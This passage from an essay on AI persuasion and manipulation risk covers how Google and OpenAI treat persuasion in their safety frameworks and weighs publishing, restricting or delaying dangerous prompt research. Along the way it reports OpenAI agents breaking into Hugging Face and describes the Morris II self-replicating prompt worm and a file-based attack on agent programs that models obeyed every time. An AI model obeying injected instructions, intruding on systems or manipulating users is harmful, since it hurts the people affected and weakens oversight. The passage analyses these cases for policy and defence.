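The definition also leaves out much of the persuasive material discussed so far. It concerns interactions with the model, so a chatbot-written manifesto that people pass to each other may not count. Google also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, and nobody seems to have set out to misuse GPT-4o to create spiral personas.

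Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes independent external testing. In a summary reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it cannot rule out that, without safeguards, the model is approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evasion of oversight. The summary does not list manipulation, which suggests that Google considers the model some way below its threshold for manipulation.

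### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the framework's first version, introduced in late 2023. A medium rating did not block a model's release, so the immediate effect of the change was that OpenAI stopped measuring this risk under the framework; no release restriction was lifted.

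The version that replaced it, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, and persuasion is no longer one of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. The last condition is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, for much the same reason that Google gives for asking for only moderate security in the persuasion category it kept.

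OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics, including Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, drew attention to the change when Fortune (2025) covered it. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (thezvi), arguing that persuasion had been a strength of the old framework and that other companies' frameworks needed it too. Google added persuasion to its own framework five months later.

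These measures don't replace what OpenAI gave up. A rule against manipulating users describes what a model should do, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone got round the rule, as a capability test would. The latest Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, lists human agency among its five values and requires models to help users make their own decisions. But OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

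The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and its model Astra approached a critical level of cyber capability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version as the one the company was applying. Neither the breach nor Astra's cyber capability concerned persuasion, so there is no particular reason to expect the category to return.

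### What researchers release and withhold

Someone who discovers a dangerous prompt or text can publish a working sample, publish only the findings, give the sample to selected people, or delay publication. Publishing only the findings suits a ClickFix page or a self-replicating prompt, because a description of either does not affect its readers the way the original does. But if an argument persuades people by its content, an accurate summary may persuade them too.

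Cohen and colleagues released the code for Morris II, shared their paper with OpenAI and Google, and presented the work as a warning meant to prevent such worms from appearing. Other researchers can use the code to repeat the experiments and test defences against the same prompt, but attackers can also use it as a starting point. The worm targeted an assistant that Cohen's team had built, so the code was not a ready-made attack on a product in use.

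Zha and Wang published the mechanism, the types of file involved and their proposed defence, but did not name the three agent programs they attacked. Omitting the names makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but it also makes it harder for other researchers to check their claim that both models complied every time, and the programs' users don't know that they need to take care. The protection is limited because anyone can read the source code of an open-source agent and look for the same weakness.

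Researchers who find a software flaw follow a standard practice of delaying disclosure, commonly for about 90 days, so that the company can patch it. When the weakness is a reader's trust in a message, delaying disclosure leaves people unprotected unless a company can use the time to retrain a model, redesign a product or block a route of attack.

Restricted access still lets a few qualified groups repeat the work. It depends on every group keeping the material safe and on the owner choosing groups that might disagree. Restricting access can also prevent outsiders from replicating the work at all, as it has for the version of GPT-4o that Lopez blames for the spiral personas.

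### When secrecy draws attention

Bostrom gives reasons both to publish less and to avoid heavy-handed secrecy. Publishing findings without a sample may still create an *idea hazard*, because knowing that something is possible can be enough to guide a capable person. Discussing public information can create an *attention hazard* by showing an adversary which of many options is worth trying. But clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

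In 2010 a user of the online forum LessWrong posted a thought experiment about a future AI that might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. On that theory, reading the post put people at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The idea, now called Roko's basilisk, became far better known than most of the forum's posts, and its supposed danger was a large part of the appeal.

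These examples are a biased sample, because successful suppression leaves no bestseller or famous thought experiment behind. The failures therefore can't show how often secrecy works. Both examples also involved removing something that people had already seen or heard about. A researcher who leaves a working prompt out of a paper attracts much less attention than a government that bans a book, especially if the paper describes the mechanism and explains the omission.

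Churilov's list of invented package names was published by accident, making it one of the few cases where someone could compare published and unpublished material. Publication had no detectable effect, but so few people had downloaded the list that the result is weak evidence about the effect of publishing a sample that gets news coverage.
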